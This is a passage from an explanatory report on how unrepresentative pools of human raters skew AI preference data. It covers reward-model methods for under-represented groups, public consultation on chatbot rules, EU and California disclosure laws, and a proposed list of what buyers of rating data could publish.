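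Where the panel and the larger dataset disagreed, the panel's answers could help correct the dataset. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a way to weight a mixed collection of preference data toward a chosen target dataset when training a reward model. A small probability sample would be a natural target. But a method like this can only give more weight to answers that someone in the larger pool gave.

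### Asking a model to play the missing raters

Some researchers hope that an AI model can stand in for groups missing from the pool. Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad tested this by giving a small vision model, Qwen2-VL-7B, a short description of a real rater and asking it to rate photographs and paintings as that person would. For one set of photographs, people aged 21 to 25 gave the lowest ratings, but the model predicted the opposite pattern across age groups.

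On Rapidata's image pairs, the model imitated individual voters, with only their country and language to describe them. The majority of its simulated votes matched the real majority 65.9% of the time, compared with 60.0% for always picking the image from the more popular generator. When Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad compared the model with voters it had not imitated, its lead over that rule shrank from 5.9 points to 0.4.

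Qwen2-VL-7B dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at this. Wang and colleagues got more encouraging results with text. When they told a range of models about raters' demographics and asked the models to reason about them, the error in predicting how offensive people overall would find a text fell by about a third, but predictions for individuals barely improved. A model might therefore help to estimate what a well-studied population thinks. But to replace older raters with a model, the company would need to check it against the data it was missing, which is data from real older people.

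### Reward models for different groups

Weights and quotas still produce one score for everybody. A company could instead train a reward model for each group and then decide openly how to combine them. The MaxMin-RLHF method does this and trains the chatbot to raise the score of whichever group is worst off. In the two-age-group example, it would stop the older group from losing every time just because it had fewer raters.

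Small groups supply little data. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) show in *SharedRep-RLHF* that MaxMin-RLHF therefore performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, which is when people would most want it to work. Their alternative first learns what the groups' preferences have in common, so data from the 800 young raters also helps the model learn the preferences of the 200 older ones. In their experiments on language tasks, this improved the win rate by up to 20%.

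*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* goes further and drops fixed groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) first learns a few basic reward functions that explain how raters differ. One might favour brevity and another warmth, for example. Each rater then gets a personal mixture:

rater's score for an answer = w₁ × (first function) + w₂ × (second function) + …

where the weights are never negative and add up to one. The method then selects a jury from among these modelled raters. Somebody who likes blunt answers can be on the jury for that reason, whatever their age.

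There is some evidence that people's past answers reveal more than their demographics. In Pakdamansavoji and Fadaeinejad's picture datasets, a full profile was useless for predicting how far a new rater would depart from the average, while a rater's scores for other pictures explained 18% to 31% of it. (Some of this is just a habit of scoring everything high or low, which wouldn't affect a choice between two pictures.)

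But learning someone's taste takes several answers from the same identifiable person. The typical rater made 67 comparisons in Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset, 19 in PRISM, and three in Teikari's test of Rapidata. A company would still need to know how common each taste is outside the pool to choose a representative jury.

Siththaranjan and colleagues' distributional method needs no information about raters. The reward model predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, and a wide range suggests that people disagree. A company could send questions with wide ranges to a better sample of raters, or choose answers that few people would strongly dislike. But the range reflects only the people in the pool, so it may be narrow on a question where people missing from the pool would have objected.

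### Asking the public about the rules

Companies can also ask a smaller, better-chosen group what the rules should be. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, recruited about 1,000 American adults for an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. The group was broadly representative by age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes on them. The results became the 75 principles that Sana and colleagues used in their test.

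Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and another on its own principles. The two were about equally capable, and the model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on a standard test of social stereotypes. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

OpenAI's 2025 collective alignment project was closer to ordinary preference collection. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people from various countries to rank chatbot answers to contested questions and explain their choices, then compared their views with its Model Spec and found that they largely agreed. It adopted some of the changes their answers suggested and rejected or postponed others.

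This approach works better for questions about values than quick taps do. A thousand people are few enough to recruit carefully, and they can think about a rule before voting on it. But the company still decides which proposals to accept, and somebody still has to interpret the rules in hard cases. Consultation leaves fewer decisions to a skewed pool, but it doesn't correct the skew.

### What companies have to disclose

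Outsiders can't judge any of these corrections without knowing how a company got its data. Chalkidis found no figure for how much preference data Google used for its Gemini models, and nothing on whether Google had filtered it. Two recent laws require companies to disclose more about training data, but the laws contain little about raters.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the European Commission issued in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027. The summary must cover data from later stages of training as well as the initial text. Bought preference data would most naturally fit under private datasets from third parties, which need only a general description. Providers must also state whether they trained on data from their own users,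 which should cover ratings given inside a chatbot. Regulators can request more detailed documentation, including how the provider obtained and selected its data, but the public can't see it.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets on their websites. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it contains personal information. The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it covers preference data.

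A company could comply with both laws by stating that it had bought human preference labels from outside vendors. It wouldn't have to publish the raters' ages or countries, what they got in return, or whether they knew what their answers were for.

### A proposal for disclosure

Survey researchers have dealt with the same problem through professional codes. The American Association for Public Opinion Research expects its members to disclose who paid for a survey, how they recruited respondents, the exact wording of the questions and how they weighted the results. The list below adapts that idea to preference data. It is a proposal, and no law or industry code currently requires it. For each major dataset, a buyer could publish:

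- the channels that supplied the judgments, such as contractors, apps or its own users, and the share from each
- what raters received, what happened if they refused, what they were told about the purpose, and the minimum age
- the number of judgments and of raters, with the share of judgments from the most active 1%
- raters' ages, countries and languages as totals, next to the same figures for the intended users, and the share of raters for whom these are unknown
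- the exact question, and how the company produced the answers that raters chose between
- the pass mark for check questions and the share of raters it excluded
- any quotas or weights, and the results of any comparison with a probability sample

These items are all totals or descriptions of method, so publishing them would not expose individual raters as long as the company merged very small groups. If vendors objected that the list would reveal their customers' business, a buyer could describe a channel as "tasks in mobile games" without naming the vendor. Most of the information should already be in the buyer's contracts and records. The comparison with a probability sample would cost extra, but it is the only item that could show whether older raters differ from other people their age.
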